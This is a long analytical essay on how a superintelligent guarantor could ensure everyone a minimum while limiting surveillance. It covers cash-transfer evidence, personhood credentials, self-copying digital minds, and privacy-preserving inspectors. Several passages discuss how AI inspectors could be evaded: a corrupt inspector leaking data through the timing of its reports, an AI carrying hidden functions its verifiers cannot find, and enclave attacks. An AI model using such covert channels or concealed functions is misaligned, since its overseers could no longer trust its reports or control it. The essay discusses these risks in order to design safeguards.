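A guarantor that sent every person on Earth the same sum of money would need only a list of people and a way to pay them. It would not need to know who was poor. The money would reach even people who are too proud to apply for help or don't know that it exists. Because the guarantor would promise only resources, not protection or wellbeing, it would have no reason to ask how anyone is doing and would rarely have to interfere with them.

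### Hayek's two kinds of security

Even some fierce critics of state power have accepted a minimum like this. In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) warned that economic planning threatens freedom, but he saw no reason why a society as rich as wartime Britain could not guarantee everyone "some minimum of food, shelter, and clothing". He also wanted the state to help organise insurance against sickness and accidents.

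Hayek opposed guaranteeing people the particular income or position they think they deserve. Suppose a glassblower's skill loses its value because someone invents a machine. He can see from his falling pay that other people need his work less, and he has a reason to find another trade. If the state keeps his pay where it was, he no longer has that reason, and the state has to order him to change trades if it still wants him to. Hayek compared the result to an army, which feeds all its soldiers and tells them all where to go.

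When the state protects only some groups, everybody else becomes less secure. Suppose a country's income is 100 and half of it goes to people with guaranteed incomes. If the total falls to 90, everyone else's income drops from 50 to 40, a loss of 20% instead of the 10% they would lose if all incomes fell in proportion.

A superintelligence would weaken part of Hayek's argument for guaranteeing people a minimum rather than their previous income. If machines did nearly all the necessary work, nobody would have to steer people into useful jobs, and a glassblower could keep both his furnace and his income. But to guarantee that income, the superintelligence would have to know what he used to earn, which it wouldn't need to know to pay a flat minimum. Privacy would therefore still be a reason to prefer the minimum, even where Hayek's economic reason no longer applied.

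Hayek left open whether people who rely on the community should "indefinitely enjoy all the same liberties as the rest". Paying everybody makes this less worrying, because it leaves no separate class of dependants whose liberties others might restrict. But if machines earned most of the world's income, nearly everyone might depend on the payment. Hayek's chapter opens with Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat becomes "who does not obey shall not eat". A guarantor that was everyone's only source of income would have the same power over people, even if it knew nothing about them except where to send the money. Universal payments therefore limit the guarantor's knowledge much better than its power. To limit its power as well, designers would have to make it unable to stop anyone's payments.

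### Having to prove that you need help

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that claiming a benefit can itself be humiliating. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) quotes Wolff's example of someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for help, he has to persuade an official that he can't get a job although other people easily can, which means making "a convincing case that one is a failure". Wolff thought this would be shameful even in an ideal egalitarian society, which gave him a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

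Firth replies that people feel shame only when they believe they lack something that gives a person value. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would believe that a person's value depends on talents employers will pay for, so admitting to lacking them would be no more shameful than admitting to being short. This seems right about the ideal society, but most claimants live among people who do judge them by their jobs. Firth's reply also doesn't address the loss of privacy, since the official still learns what the man can't do.

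A superintelligence could work out from his records that he would never find a job, and pay him without the interview. But if only people with few talents received the money, he could infer from the payment what the machine had concluded about him. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines letters that a "State Equality Board" encloses with its cheques. In the letter to ugly and awkward people, the board regrets that nobody wants to be their friend and hopes that the money will console them. Anderson points out that leaving out the letters wouldn't help much, because everyone would know why the cheques came.

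Anderson objects to the view that a state should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. To apply it, officials must decide which is which. If a man who began smoking as a soldier gets lung cancer, they must judge whether he should have resisted harder, given the stress of combat and pressure from his friends. Anderson calls these "grossly intrusive, moralizing judgments" and says that they interfere with privacy and liberty. A superintelligence would make them more accurately, but only by looking into the man's nerves, friendships and childhood. A flat payment requires no such judgments, because it goes to smokers and non-smokers alike.

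Anderson isn't arguing for an unconditional income, though. She finds it embarrassing that a recent egalitarian theory would have the state support able-bodied surfers who don't want to work. Her argument is a much stronger objection to judging how people came to need help than to checking whether they need it.

### Whom a targeted benefit misses

Targeting benefits leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of exclusion leaves out someone who needs the money, and an error of inclusion pays someone who doesn't. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults with an average income of $40,000, 100 people are below the floor, and each needs $10,000 to get above it. A benefits office that checks applicants pays 80 of those 100 and mistakenly pays 45 of the other 900.

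| | Targeted | Universal |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who receive $10,000 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Poor people who get nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Recipients who were already above the floor | 45 | 900 |
| Total cost | $1.25 million | $10 million |
| Share of the town's income | 3.1% | 25% |
| Share if AI makes the town ten times richer | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Today, targeting saves the town 22% of its income, which is a good reason to accept a benefits office. Once the town is ten times richer, targeting saves only 2.2% of its income, but it still leaves 20 people below the floor, and officials still look into the affairs of everyone who applies.

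In general, if the payment is $g$, average income is $y$ and a targeted scheme pays a share $a$ of the population, targeting saves

$$\frac{(1-a)\,g}{y}$$

of total income. The saving shrinks towards zero as $y$ grows, but only if $g$ stays where it is. If the townspeople come to think that a decent minimum is a quarter of the average income, paying everyone will always cost 25%. Rents might also rise as people got richer, since AI can't make more land in the middle of town. Great wealth makes it cheap to pay everyone enough for food and medicine, but not necessarily enough to keep up with the neighbours.

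The source of the money may matter more than the amount. If AI companies or robots produced most of the wealth and a public fund owned a share of them, the fund could pay for the guaranteed minimum out of its dividends without checking anyone's wages, which a tax office has to do.

### What a thousand dollars a month changed

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the health effects of one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash, which began in November 2020. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, received $1,000 a month to spend on anything, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

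In the first year, recipients were much less stressed and much less likely to go short of food than the comparison group. Both benefits faded. By the second year their mental health was no better, and by the end of the trial they were no better able to meet their food needs. Over the full three years, the researchers could rule out improvements of more than 0.03 standard deviations in mental health and 0.02 in physical health (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). Recipients didn't sleep or exercise more, although they went to hospitals and dentists more often and spent about $20 more a month on medical care.

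These results cover only three years in the lives of people whose average age was 30, and the first year fell during the pandemic. Too few people died to show whether the money saved lives. Miller and colleagues also note that people may gain a lot from being able to buy what they value most, even if it doesn't improve their health.

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a German trial, which compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who didn't. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. Recipients slept longer, saw more of their friends and saved about a third of the money. Most of the benefit remained eighteen months after the last payment.

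All the German participants lived alone when the trial began, while the American households had three members on average. Bohmann and colleagues think this helps explain the difference, because $1,000 goes less far among three people and one person may not get to decide how to spend it. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state than the United States. The German group was small and excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit, so we may learn little from it about those in the worst trouble.

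Cash may help most where people lack basic things that money can buy. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of a review of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the programmes improved ten of the thirteen outcomes the reviewers examined, including food security, psychological wellbeing and children's height for their age. This evidence matters more to a worldwide guarantor than the American trial does, since most of the world's poorest people live in such countries.

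But raising average wellbeing does not guarantee everyone a minimum. Suppose that wellbeing follows a bell curve in the invented world of 8 billion people, with 2% below the floor, and that universal payments raise everybody's wellbeing by 0.31 standard deviations, as in Germany. The share below the floor would fall from 2% to about 0.9%. The payments would lift nearly 90 million people above the floor without watching anybody, but some 73 million would remain below it, nine times as many as the guarantor's promise allowed.

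### The same money in different lives

The economist Amartya Sen explained in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, why equal resources can leave people very unequally well off. A man who can't walk needs far more money than his neighbour to get about, and a pregnant woman needs more food than her husband. If $x$ is a bundle of resources, what person $i$ can do and be with it is

$$b_i = f_i(x),$$

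where $f_i$ depends on the person's body, health and surroundings. A resource floor guarantees $x$, but whether someone is in misery depends on $f_i$, which this guarantor has promised not to look at.

Suppose everyone receives $10,000 a year, which is enough for 99% of people, but the other 1% need $24,000 because of a disability. The guarantor could give everyone $24,000, but with 8 billion people this would cost an extra $112 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy in 2025. Paying the extra $14,000 only to people with disabilities would cost 1% as much, but somebody would have to check who they were.

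Some of these needs can be met without a check, by giving out things that only people who need them want. People who don't need dialysis don't want it, so a clinic can treat anyone who turns up. Hayek supported sickness insurance partly for a similar reason, that the availability of help doesn't usually make people careless about falling ill. The clinic would learn what was wrong with its patients, as clinics do now, but nobody else would have to. Giving a home helper to everyone who asked would be harder, because nearly anyone would like someone else to cook and clean, though a superintelligence with plenty of robots might manage it.

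This still does nothing for people who don't ask for help. The clinic would treat the depressed woman who stays in bed, but only if she went. Her misery is the strongest objection to guaranteeing only resources, and it would hold however much wealth there was.

Promising wellbeing instead of resources raises problems besides the monitoring. Anderson describes an objection by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about Tiny Tim and Scrooge, from Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. If Tim would be cheerful without his wheelchair and the money it cost would console Scrooge, a state that aimed to make people equally happy would have to give the money to Scrooge. Tim is better off with a guarantor that promises him a wheelchair however happy he is.

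### When somebody else takes the money

A guarantor can confirm that a payment reached a woman's account, but not that she got to spend it. Her husband may demand her card or make her hand over the cash each month. Paying each person instead of each household helps, because she at least starts with money of her own and may be able to save enough to leave him.

The guarantor could make theft harder without watching anyone. If it paid $10,000 a year in daily amounts, a thief could take only about $27 at a time. It could also let a recipient hide part of her balance, or take some of her share as meals eaten at a canteen, leaving less money to steal. These measures would probably stop a street thief, but not a man who lived with her and could make her unlock the account every evening. The guarantor could discover him only by examining how she spent her money or what happened at home.

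A universal payment for a child normally goes to a parent, so the child has no control over it. In one American trial, mothers on low incomes received about $15,000 over four years. According to Family Perspective's *In Research Digest* (2026), this didn't improve the mothers' mental health or their reports of their children's health. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, found no effect on the children's development at age four. These results don't suggest that the mothers wasted the money, since it raised their incomes by only 18% and some benefits may appear later. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, lists a randomised trial in which cash for mothers slowed their children's biological ageing.

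Free school meals for every pupil get food to children directly, without testing anyone's income. But they don't reach babies or children whose parents keep them at home. The guarantor could invest part of each child's share until the child turned 18, which would stop parents from spending it but wouldn't buy food today. Whether small children benefit from the guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on adults whom the guarantor has agreed not to watch.

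### One person, one share

Even a guarantor that asks nothing about anyone's needs has to stop people from claiming more than once. If one person in a thousand enrolled 50 times, the guarantor's costs would rise by about 5%. AI has made it easier to invent claimants, because it can produce convincing faces, voices and documents.

One solution is to scan people's eyes. World, a project of a company co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, uses a metal sphere called the Orb to photograph a person's irises and turn the pattern into a code. A match with an existing code indicates that the person has already enrolled. Suppose such a scan wrongly matched two strangers once in every trillion comparisons. Enrolling 8 billion people one after another would take about 32 billion billion comparisons, so the system would wrongly reject about 32 million people. If the errors for each eye were independent,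 requiring both eyes to match before rejecting anyone would reduce that number to almost zero.

The greater danger is that someone could steal the collection of codes. The thief might then be able to recognise people by their eyes for life, since nobody can get new eyes. World has responded by splitting the codes into encrypted pieces that several organisations hold.

Passport offices could check identity instead, but the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and they are likely to be among the poorest. An eye scan can enrol them without papers.

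Whichever check people pass at the start, they needn't reveal who they are each time they claim. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which prove that someone is a real person without saying which one. A payment fund could use them like this:

1. Marta visits an issuer, such as a passport office or a scanning centre, and shows that she is a living person who hasn't enrolled before.
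2. Her phone makes up a long secret number, $s$, and gives the issuer a scrambled version. The issuer adds this to a public list and notes that Marta has had her one entry. It never sees $s$.
3. When she claims her January payment, her phone calculates a tag, $t = H(s, \text{fund}, \text{January})$. The function $H$ always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to $s$.
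4. The phone sends the fund this tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that the tag comes from the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without showing which.
5. The fund pays if the tag is new. If Marta claims again in January, her phone can produce only the same tag, and the fund refuses.

Marta's tag for February will be different, so the fund can't tell that it is paying the same person. The issuer knows that she enrolled but not whether she ever claimed. She also needs a private way to receive the money, because a bank account in her name would identify her.

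A credential can't find people who enrol twice; the check at the start has to do that. The real choice is between scanning people every time they claim and scanning them once:

| | Eye scan for every payment | One check, then a credential |
|---|---|---|
| What the fund learns each month | Which enrolled person claimed, and where | That some enrolled person claimed |
| A thief steals the data | Marta can't change her eyes | The issuer cancels her entry and makes another |
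| Marta's husband wants her money | He has to bring her to the scanner | He needs only her phone and code |
| Marta dies | Payments stop | Her family can claim until the credential expires |

The more private method makes it easier for other people to claim Marta's money. A rich fund can afford some false claims. If credentials lasted five years and families kept claiming for everyone who died, the fund would be paying for about 150 million dead people at any time, or 2% of the total. That loss seems acceptable if it avoids tracking the living. A husband taking his wife's phone is a more serious problem, because it leaves her with nothing and the fund has no way to detect it.

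A superintelligence might still identify Marta from the time of her claim or the location of her phone. Credentials mean a fund doesn't need to know who she is, but they can't stop a guarantor with other information from working it out.

### Current plans for sharing AI wealth

Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss payments of this kind, mainly in the United States. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI and could pay its returns directly to citizens, whatever their starting wealth. According to Dmytro Syzov's InternetUA article (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested giving the fund 5% of OpenAI, with other AI companies giving similar stakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the plan as relying on donated shares instead of taxpayers'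 money, so running it wouldn't require information about anyone's income.

The public stakes in AI companies proposed so far would pay each person little. OpenAI was worth $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A 5% stake would be worth $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would give each of them $5. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to take half the shares of major AI companies through a one-off tax. His office expects this to create a $7 trillion fund, which at the same rate would pay each American about $820 a year. Paying each American $10,000 a year would require a fund of $85 trillion, 100 times OpenAI's value in June. AI would have to make these companies far more profitable before their dividends could support anyone.

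All these plans would require a register of eligible people and a way to pay each of them once, but none would require information about how anyone was living. They would also exclude the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States. Hayek warned in a footnote of serious international problems if merely being a citizen of one country gave people a right to live better than others. Those problems would become more serious if one country's machines produced most of the world's income.

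Some other offers come with conditions. Santens reports that President Donald Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress. Such a payment requires almost no information about its recipients, but it lets the payer reward them for how they vote. Santens also reports that residents of a Pennsylvania township rejected a data-centre developer's offer of $10,000 per household, which, unlike Barbara James, they could afford to refuse.

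### Minds that can copy themselves

A fixed payment for every person becomes much harder to sustain if some of those people are digital minds. The human population would take about 80 years to double at its current growth rate, while a digital mind might copy itself in an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would therefore require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

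Suppose a fund pays each of 8 billion humans $100,000 a year, and one digital mind joins them. It copies itself once a day, and so does every copy. After 33 days, the copies outnumber humans. If the fund stays the same size and is split equally, each share falls below $3,000 on the 38th day, too little for many humans to live on. The copies might still be comfortable, since running a digital mind may cost much less than feeding a person. This is an extreme case of Sen's point, because a digital mind could live in luxury on a share that would leave a human starving.

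The credential scheme would happen to protect the fund from minds that copy themselves. Each copy would have the same secret number, so all the copies would produce the same tag and receive one payment between them. But a million copies living on one payment could all fall below the guaranteed minimum. If each copy matters morally, the guarantor would be saving money by failing to keep its promise to nearly all of them.

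Another option is to divide resources between humans and digital minds in advance. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a forum post about another paper by Shulman and Bostrom, describes a bargain in which digital minds get 99.99% of society's resources and humans get 0.01%. If digital workers made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be a hundred times today's whole economy. Digital minds could then copy themselves without starving humans, though they could still dilute one another's shares.

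Yudkowsky's minimum share of computing power for each new citizen of the Sysop's world suggests a better rule. If whoever creates a mind has to provide this minimum from their own share, no one else loses anything. Someone with a thousand times the minimum could create at most 999 copies of themselves. Each copy would start life with the guaranteed minimum, at least of computing power.

This rule restricts liberty, since some digital minds may want to copy themselves as much as humans want children. Shulman and Bostrom answer that people would probably accept limits on human births too if humans could multiply as fast as digital minds. That seems right, and requiring parents only to provide for their offspring is about as mild as such a limit could be. But the rule also requires monitoring. A mind that someone creates in secret has no share, no credential and perhaps no way to contact the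 guarantor. The guarantor can find it only by checking what runs on private computers.

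## Inspection that discloses almost nothing, and the case of minds inside computers

A digital mind created in secret is the hardest case for a guarantee. Its owner could torment it for as long as the computer had power. It can't enrol with the guarantor, ask to leave or spend a payment, because any message it sends passes through a computer its owner controls. Neighbours can't hear it, and a doctor can't examine it because it has no body.

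### Worlds that nobody can enter

One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for proposing the Sysop was the danger of a "hell polis", his name for a sealed polis whose victims nobody could rescue. A polis like those in Egan's novel might be a few metres across and hold trillions of inhabitants. If a Sysop ran underneath every community, anyone who tried to build a hell polis would be using the Sysop's own machinery, and the Sysop would step in.

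He wrote that he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop if neither hell polises nor aggressive superintelligences were a real danger, or if a Sysop wouldn't help. He added that it would count in favour of separate civilisations if the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops outweighed that of people in hell polises. Few people would believe it did if the victims numbered in the trillions, but someone who thinks of privacy as a right won't agree to settle the matter by adding up frustration.

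A few cruel people could create an enormous number of victims. If one person in a billion would build a hell polis, and each had a computer able to run a billion minds, then in a world of 8 billion people, eight owners would create as many victims as there are humans. The guarantor could miss 3% of humans and still keep its promise to leave at most 0.1% below the floor, but missing just one of these computers could break that promise, because it could hold a billion victims.

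Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home. They add that an AI might create minds within its own thoughts and mistreat them, so protecting them could mean monitoring what an AI thinks. They offer all of this tentatively, and say it isn't obvious whether any present AI is conscious.

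That uncertainty makes the case for inspecting every computer fairly weak today. The case would become much stronger if people learned to make minds that clearly could suffer. The inspections might then have to reach ordinary homes. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. The best graphics cards for home computers now come close to that speed when they work with low-precision numbers.

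Digital minds would also lose more privacy than humans would. A digital citizen's computer is both her home and her brain, so an inspector with full access to it can read everything she remembers and thinks.

### Telling whether a program suffers

A program's output may not reveal whether it is suffering, even if it prints "I am in pain" or "I am content." Philosophers have proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent for protecting digital minds without first settling what consciousness is. Under this strategy, nobody may create an advanced digital system unless people can infer its experiences from the way it works. Someone then monitors the system for the signs that accompany suffering in humans and keeps it out of any state that shows them.

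The access step relies on an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about a woman who is looking at a red apple:

1. Surgeons replace her neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs, changing up to a tenth of her brain at a time, until all of it is silicon.
2. Suppose the silicon brain has a very different experience, and sees the apple as green. Ten steps are enough to replace the whole brain, so at least one of them must have changed her experience a good deal.
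3. The surgeons could switch her back and forth across that step, and the apple's colour would keep jumping.
4. Her brain works in the same way throughout, so she would go on insisting that nothing had changed.
5. A healthy, rational person surely couldn't miss this, so the silicon brain's experience is probably much like the original one.

A system passes the test if a series of this kind could connect it to a normal human, even if nobody ever carries out the surgery. The last step is the weakest, because psychologists have found that people can overlook large changes in a scene. But they do so mostly when they aren't attending to the thing that changes, and the woman is staring at the apple, so she is less likely to overlook a change.

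The strategy permits very little. A whole brain emulation, which is software that copies the workings of a particular brain, could pass. Systems built by machine learning almost certainly couldn't, because their designs don't resemble a brain's closely enough. That includes the strongest AI systems of 2026, if they count as advanced. Engineers can't test a new design by building the series, because they would have to create the system that the rule forbids until it passes. They would have to establish the connection by theory alone. The proposal discusses loosening the rule, for example to allow emulations with an artificial version of pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it.

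Access, Monitor, Prevent is a rule for people who want to behave well, and a torturer will ignore it. It could still help an inspector, who could check whether a computer holds any advanced system of a forbidden type, or a permitted one in a forbidden state, instead of deciding whether an alien program suffers. But the inspector would then flag every powerful neural network, including many that feel nothing.

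### The inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers without any legitimately private information leaking out. Their inspector is itself a digital mind, and an inspection would go like this:

1. The designers publish the inspector's source code, so that everyone concerned can check how it works.
2. A copy of the inspector enters a private computer and gets full access to everything on it.
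3. It works out whether anyone is committing a crime there, such as torturing a digital mind.
4. It reports its verdict and nothing else.
5. It discards its memories of the inspection.

Only the inspector has seen the owner's letters, photographs and unfinished novel, and it no longer remembers them. On some accounts of privacy, its having seen them is still a loss. This is limited-disclosure inspection, and its answer to the liberal objection differs from the other replies. Something must examine every case, but neither the guarantor nor anyone else has to learn what it saw.

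The idea goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), which imagines two states that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. Each contributes emulations to a joint team of monitors. The monitors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they may send only public messages too short to hide a code. Regularly returning them to a saved state erases what they have learned. Each state can then let the team examine all its territory without giving the other side military secrets.

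Shulman's monitors agree to their own deletion because they care more about the team's aims than about their own survival. Some people would see such a reset as no worse than forgetting a night out, while others would call it death. If an inspector's welfare matters, a guarantor that makes billions of copies of the inspector, shows some of them torture and then resets them all has to ask whether the copies themselves have the guaranteed minimum.

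### How little a verdict gives away

Information theory measures how much a message tells its recipient in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the chance of a "yes" is $p$, the average information in a verdict is

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Suppose an inspector checks a computer every day and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying "yes" each time. The entropy $H$ of each verdict is then about 0.011 bits, so a year of verdicts carries at most 4.2 bits. Picking out one person from everybody on Earth takes 33 bits, and one second of ordinary video carries about a million.

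Daily checks may be far too rare for digital minds. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one lives through about 2,700 years between checks. Checking every second would cut this to about 12 days and reveal hardly anything more. If the chance of a "yes" at some point in the day is still one in a thousand, the day's 86,400 verdicts carry only about 0.028 bits in total, because nearly all of them are the expected "no".

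These figures hold only if the inspector can't communicate in any other way. If it reports once a day but can choose the exact second, that choice can carry up to 16.4 bits. Over a month, a corrupt inspector could send 490 bits this way, enough for about 60 characters of text, such as someone's password, even if every verdict were "no". The inspector should therefore report at a fixed time and in a fixed format.

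A more serious problem is that the number of bits disclosed has very little to do with the amount of harm. If one person in a thousand opposes the government, the answer to "Is this person a dissident?" discloses exactly as little on average as the answer to "Is someone being tortured here?" In a country of 80 million people, the answers would identify 80,000 dissidents, and the complete list would take up about 114 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Limited disclosure would help a secret police force by sparing it a search through everyone's irrelevant personal data.

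### What cryptography adds

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of systems like this. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. A driving licence reveals more than it needs to, since a customer who only has to prove her age must also show the barman her name and address.

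Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which apply to the inspector as follows:

| Part | What the inspector would need |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The guarantor never sees what is on the computer |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the verdict to other facts |
| Input verification | The inspector has examined the real computer, not a decoy |
| Output verification | The approved program ran, and nobody altered its verdict |
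| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question without authority |

An inspector that forgets what it has read helps only with input privacy. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) defines input privacy as processing information "without gaining interpretable access to it". This is stricter than what Bostrom and Shulman describe, since their inspector can read everything. Cryptographers have found ways to meet the stricter standard.

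One of them is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate something together from data that none of them can read. Suppose two households want to add up their private numbers, 7 and 5. The first splits its 7 into three random-looking shares, 62, 81 and 64, which add up to 207, or 7 if only the last two digits count. The second splits its 5 into 13, 50 and 42 in the same way. Three companies each receive one share from each household and add the two together, keeping only the last two digits, which gives 75, 31 and 6. These add up to 112, so the answer is 12, and no company has learned either household's number. Multiplication also works but requires the companies to exchange messages. Since any program can be built from additions and multiplications, the companies could in principle run an entire inspection this way.

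Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets one party calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read.

Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, sketches how a state could use such tools for mass surveillance. Companies keep their customers' data, and a government agency supplies a program that recognises signs of crime. An independent body checks that the program doesn't accuse too many innocent people. The companies and the agency then use secure computation to run the program on the data jointly, and the agency receives only a list of suspects. Parts of this are already feasible. A Danish sugar beet auction in 2008 used secure computation to keep the bids of more than a thousand bidders secret, and developers in Estonia built a system to detect tax fraud without exposing companies' accounts, though the state didn't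 adopt it.

### What works in 2026

Secure computation works well for small tasks. Since 2024, iPhones have been able to use homomorphic encryption to look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the company that runs the directory. Inspecting a whole computer is a far larger task. Garfinkel, writing mostly in 2017, estimated that training a neural network would be about a thousand times slower with multiparty computation, and very roughly a billion times slower with fully homomorphic encryption. In 2023 a system called PUMA ran a small language model by multiparty computation and took about five minutes to produce each word or word fragment. Later methods are faster, but still much slower than ordinary computing.

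Suppose an inspector working in the open uses 1% of the computing power of the computer it inspects. A thousandfold slowdown would make each inspection use as much computing power as ten such computers, and a billionfold slowdown as much as ten million. Garfinkel notes that available computing power has historically grown about a hundredfold each decade, but similar growth in the future wouldn't help much because the computers that need inspecting would become more powerful at the same rate. The guarantor would need better methods or specialised chips, which a superintelligence might find, though nobody can count on that.

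The practical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents from everyone, including the chip's owner, and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Running a program this way is only slightly slower. Apple has used a related design since 2024 to process some AI requests on its servers. The servers are meant to delete a user's data after answering, and Apple publishes their software so that outsiders can check it. This is quite close to an inspector that forgets, but it is designed to protect users from the company, whereas a guarantor would also have to protect the inspector from the user.

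### Can people verify that it forgets?

Published source code shows what an inspector should do, but not that a given machine is running that code. The owner can check a copy's digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The code itself is harder to check. If the inspector is a neural network, most of it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them everything it might do.

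Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AIs that enforce treaties. If the cleverer party builds the AI, that party could hide a function in it that the other will never find. They suggest that the less clever party should design the AI and the cleverer one should inspect it. For a guarantor, this would mean that humans design the inspector and the superintelligence approves it. The method fails if humans can't design a good enough inspector, which is quite likely if it has to recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds. Most people also couldn't check the inspector themselves, and would have to trust experts who said they had.

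Perhaps the owner doesn't need to know whether the inspector forgets. It could run on a separate machine in her house, with a cable that brings in data from her computer and a single outgoing line that can carry only one word a day. After the inspector sent its verdict, she could wipe the machine herself, which would erase whatever it had learned, even if its designers had secretly told it to remember.

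The guarantor would have the opposite worry, that the owner would tamper with the machine and send "no" every day. Putting the inspector in a secure enclave might not prevent this. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from the leading chipmakers' enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a torturer with a machine in the basement would have. A superintelligence could probably design a more secure enclave, but an honest owner would then have a box in her house that she couldn't open, and would have to trust its maker about what was inside.

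### Who chooses the question?

US law shows how much depends on what an inspection looks for. As Garfinkel explains, the Supreme Court has held that using a sniffer dog isn't a "search" if the dog can report only unlawful activity, does so accurately enough and doesn't trespass. This seems reasonable for bombs, but if a state made dissent a crime, then by the same reasoning a perfectly accurate detector of dissidents wouldn't be conducting a search either. Garfinkel warns that this kind of surveillance helps to enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones, and Shulman writes that teams of identical monitors could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

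The intrusiveness of inspection helps restrain governments from enforcing bad laws. If the police had to read everybody's letters to find the dissidents, many people who weren't dissidents would object. If the inspection never inconvenienced them, they would lose that reason to object.

The inspector's question could also broaden without anybody intending harm. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs as things that regulation might cover inside computers once most economic life takes place there. Each addition might win a vote, and after a few decades the inspector might be looking for anything illegal while still reporting only one word.

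Cryptography can make the question harder to change. Secret sharing, which hides a number in random-looking pieces, can also divide the key that authorises a new question among ten bodies, such as courts, parliaments and associations of digital minds, so that at least seven must agree to any change. Everyone could see when the question changed, which people in the Dutch districts that SyRI searched could not, because its risk model was secret. But seven bodies could still agree on something terrible, and Trask and colleagues say that their tools are morally neutral and that one must always ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal.

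The meaning of "Is someone being tortured here?" also depends on what the inspector's training has led it to count as torture. Bostrom and Shulman would allow well-off digital actors to play characters in agony, but they note that an actor absorbed in a role might create a character within itself that really suffers. Engineers who retrain the inspector to handle such cases change the question, even if its published wording stays the same. The seven bodies would therefore have to approve every update to the inspector.

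### Can encryption hide the crime?

A torturer could also use homomorphic encryption to run his victim in encrypted form. If he kept the key elsewhere, an inspector with full access to the computer would find only scrambled numbers. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

Computing on encrypted data is currently slow, which limits both private inspection and this crime. If encryption slowed a mind a billionfold, one that normally ran a million times faster than a human would take nearly three years to live through a day. With a thousandfold slowdown, it would still run a thousand times faster than a human. Faster methods would therefore help inspectors protect privacy, but they would also help torturers escape inspection, and it is hard to see how the guarantor could get one effect without the other.

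A superintelligence could forbid anyone to run a large program that its inspector can't read. That would deprive many honest people of a useful protection, including digital minds that encrypt themselves so that nobody can copy or kidnap them. A milder rule would let them give their keys to the inspector alone, for the length of the inspection. Anyone who refused would stand out, and the inspector would need a third verdict of "can't tell" for them.

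Inspectors also can't check a torturer's computer if the guarantor doesn't know it exists. Researchers have worked out how a country could prove that a warhead it is dismantling is genuine without revealing the design, but Garfinkel cautions that it is much harder to prove that a forbidden thing exists nowhere within a country's borders. To rule out hidden hell polises, the guarantor would have to track chip sales, watch for unexplained heat and electricity use, and search places where someone might have built a computer from scratch. A forgetful program can't do this alone, because the work takes place outside the computer.

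### Acting on the verdict

A "yes" helps only if the guarantor can act on it. It must be able to stop the program, get the victim out and give it somewhere to live, even if the machine's owner objects. Since it can't know in advance which machine will produce a "yes", it needs that power over all of them. Limited disclosure reduces what the guarantor knows but not its power, so the worry that such power dominates people remains.

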